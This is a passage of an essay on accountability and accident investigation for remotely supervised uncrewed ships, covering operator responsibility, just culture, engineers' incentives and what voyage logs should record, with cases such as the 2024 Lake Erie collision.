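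The best argument for naming a responsible human is that it keeps owners careful. When a dozen companies contribute to a ship, each can blame another after an accident. Ramidi warns that unless companies settle who has authority beforehand, investigations may become disputes over system boundaries and contract wording. A named master or operator has a personal reason to refuse an unsafe voyage, and the owner has to persuade that person before the ship can sail.

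Guidance for small vessels already requires the master and remote operator of an uncrewed vessel to be formally nominated, according to an account of a near miss by CHIRP, a confidential programme for reporting safety incidents. One person may hold both roles on a small vessel, but a remote operator can control only one vessel at a time. That limit matters as much as naming them, because it keeps the duty within what one person can do.

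Owners may take less care when nobody is aboard. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes a survey vessel that capsized and raises the question of whether its owners and decision-makers accepted a higher risk because it was uncrewed. This is an open question about a single accident. Naming a responsible person ashore also wouldn't change the fact that there was nobody aboard to get hurt.

Naming a responsible operator works only if that person can refuse extra ships and the owner also faces the consequences. If an owner can replace an operator who refuses a thirteenth ship, and the operator takes the blame for any accident, naming the operator gives the owner less reason to be careful. It would be better to also name the manager who sets the workload, and to give operators a written right to refuse more ships than they can watch.

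#### When control was impossible

The BOAUT safety case includes the condition that operators should not be blamed where meaningful control was impossible. This would protect the operator in the late handover, who had authority and a joystick but no time. An operator who had six minutes, a readable picture of the flag and no other calls could still be blamed.

Owners could misuse the condition by claiming that control was impossible and so the accident was nobody's fault. Porter and colleagues would reject this, because responsibility has to trace back to the people and institutions that built, approved and deployed the system, including whoever decided to run a ship that its operator could not control.

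Aviation has a comparable rule in the EU's definition of "just culture", quoted by Johnsen and Park, which protects front-line staff from punishment for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In a remote operations centre, this would protect an operator who checked a call and got it wrong, but not one who had muted the phone. Operators might also report near misses more readily, which would give the centre a chance to fix a bad display before it contributed to an accident.

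### The engineers' dilemma

Fear of blame can also affect the people who design the operator's display. According to Asplund and Ulfvengren, engineers normally protect themselves from blame by testing a product against its requirements before release. These tests can't guarantee safety in a situation nobody foresaw. If the operator then acts on wrong information from the display, the engineers who supplied it are more obviously part of the failure.

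How exposed they are depends on how much of the ship still works. When most of the automation is sound, an operator can phone somebody to confirm or reject an uncertain report. An operator steering a badly damaged ship has much less attention to spare for checking, so whether the ship is saved may depend on whether the information is correct and how the engineers present it.

Engineers can therefore help operators most when much of the engineers' own technology has failed and they are most accountable. Asplund and Ulfvengren think this is why firms may be tempted to switch off the information services. Suppose a failing radar still shows a sandbank correctly but puts other vessels in the wrong place. A cautious firm might turn off the whole display. The operator would no longer be misled about the other vessels, but also wouldn't see the sandbank and could run aground on it.

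Withdrawing the radar picture doesn't remove the firm's causal responsibility, because an omission can also be a necessary part of what went wrong. It may still reduce the firm's legal risk, since a false echo on a recording is easier to point to than a warning the operator never saw. Leaving the picture on and labelling the radar unreliable for moving vessels would serve the operator better.

Asplund and Ulfvengren recommend that engineering firms keep learning from ships in service and update their systems quickly. Reports on these ships should come from a wide range of people, including outsiders who noticed a ship doing something odd. A harbour official's complaint about a near miss could then reach the engineers before somebody gets hurt. The researchers inferred the dilemma from their work with operators and did not study engineering firms, so it is unknown how often firms would give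 in to the temptation.

### Accidents involving uncrewed vessels

At least one completed investigation involved a remotely supervised vessel. On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot pleasure boat travelling at about 20 knots hit an uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie. The research vessel was a SeaTrac SP-48, about 16 feet long, operated by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that its pilot was working from home with the vessel's navigational cameras and video recording turned off. The collision destroyed the research vessel and slightly injured the man driving the boat.

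According to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026), the vessel was holding its position automatically, returning to preset waypoints if it drifted outside a 150-foot radius. The pilot was passively monitoring it, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found insufficient for an area that recreational boats often use.

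An override switch open to the public would not have helped the man on the boat, because he had little chance of seeing the vessel. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, and the waves were three feet high. His radar and AIS were off, as the rules allowed for a boat of that size. The pilot could control the vessel but had no camera picture that might have shown the boat coming. At 20 knots, the boat covered its last nautical mile in three minutes, perhaps long enough for a pilot who was watching to broadcast a warning.

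NTSB addressed its October 2026 recommendations to organisations. It asked SeaTrac to make the vessel easier to detect. It asked NOAA to test whether other boats can detect its vessels, and to match its monitoring to each vessel's actual level of autonomy. It asked the Coast Guard to create national standards, because the industry had none for such vessels in these waters. NTSB does not decide liability, so its findings leave open who should pay. But it did not treat the pilot's inadequate monitoring as one person's failing, which makes this a good example of how to avoid a crumple zone.

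The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) is investigating a similar case, in which the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend collided with the uncrewed vessel X-18 in a North Sea wind farm on 19 September 2025. Riviera describes X-18 as a survey-class vessel. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* gives an anonymous account of a similar accident, in which the crew transfer vessel was heading into the sun's reflection and its crew reportedly didn't see the low-lying uncrewed vessel, which sank immediately.

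None of these accounts mentions anyone calling a centre to ask for human control, so they can't show how an investigator would treat a dismissed call or a false alarm.

### What the logs have to record

Investigations of crewed ships show that much can stay unexplained without recordings. In October 2023, the cargo ships Verity and Polesie collided in the North Sea, and five of Verity's crew died. The Maritime Executive's *UK Report on Fatal 2023 Collision Finds Vessels Did Not Follow Safety* (2026) reports that Verity had no voyage data recorder, a ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, because its age and size exempted it. Some key witnesses had died, and interviews with others were restricted. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) could not fully explain the decisions of Polesie's watchkeeper or of the traffic service staff.

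MAIB established that the traffic service intervened late and didn't use the standard phrases that might have conveyed the danger. The service's second attempt came so late that MAIB called it "counterproductive". Someone investigating a dismissed call would also need to know when the caller spoke and exactly what they said, because "there's a small boat ahead of you" and "there are four divers in the water ahead of you" should produce different responses.

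Witnesses may also stay silent. NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* reports that several of the cutter's crew declined to speak to investigators, and that the cutter had no voyage data recorder. An operator who fears prosecution might well refuse to speak too, and a crewless ship would have no witnesses on the bridge.

| Accident | What the investigator has to decide | What to record |
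|---|---|---|
| Late handover | Whether the operator had time to prevent the collision | When the software detected the danger, when the alert appeared ashore, when the ship confirmed the takeover, and every command and response |
| Dismissed call | Whether a reasonable operator would have believed the caller | The audio of the call, the screens the operator opened, the unlabelled camera picture, other calls waiting and the reason for dismissal |
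| False alarm | Whether the call justified the manoeuvre, and whether a safer one was available | The caller's words and position, how the display presented the report, the charted depths, nearby traffic and the ship's original route |

The ship's clock and the control centre's clock have to agree. If the ship's is ten seconds ahead, an operator who appears to have had 15 seconds to respond may have had five or 25, depending on which events each clock recorded. The log should keep what the operator's screen displayed as well as what the sensors detected, because a clear picture of the diver's flag in the ship's memory doesn't show that the operator saw it.

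For the false alarm, the investigator also needs to know what the ship would have done if nobody had called for human control. The owner should preserve the software version and its inputs so that engineers can rerun the encounter without the takeover and check whether the software planned to pass safely, though they can't determine exactly how other vessels would have responded.

The ship should send a copy of the log to shore during the voyage, since the recorder may be lost if the ship sinks. The ship also needs its own copy for the minutes when the link is down. If someone switches off a camera, a recording or an information service, the log should show who did it and when. These entries would help investigators examining a vessel like NOAA's, and would make it harder for an engineering firm to withdraw information unnoticed.

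The last few minutes before an accident explain only part of it. Johnsen and Park draw on a method from Australian accident investigators that starts with the events, then works outwards to local conditions, safety barriers, the organisation and the regulator. Two days after the Lake Erie collision, NOAA (2024) reported in an incident notice that the Coast Guard was asking about the vessel's operations, characteristics, lighting and collision-avoidance system. For the diving site, an investigator would also want the centre's staffing records, the operator's training and the instructions for handling calls.

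Even with complete logs, an investigator can't judge whether an operator acted reasonably without knowing how other operators behave. Ramidi wants owners to document interventions, communications outages, false alarms and near misses in normal service, and investigators could use this record for the comparison. If nine out of ten operators with the same display and workload would also have dismissed the harbour official, punishing the one who did would leave the next group of divers in the same danger.
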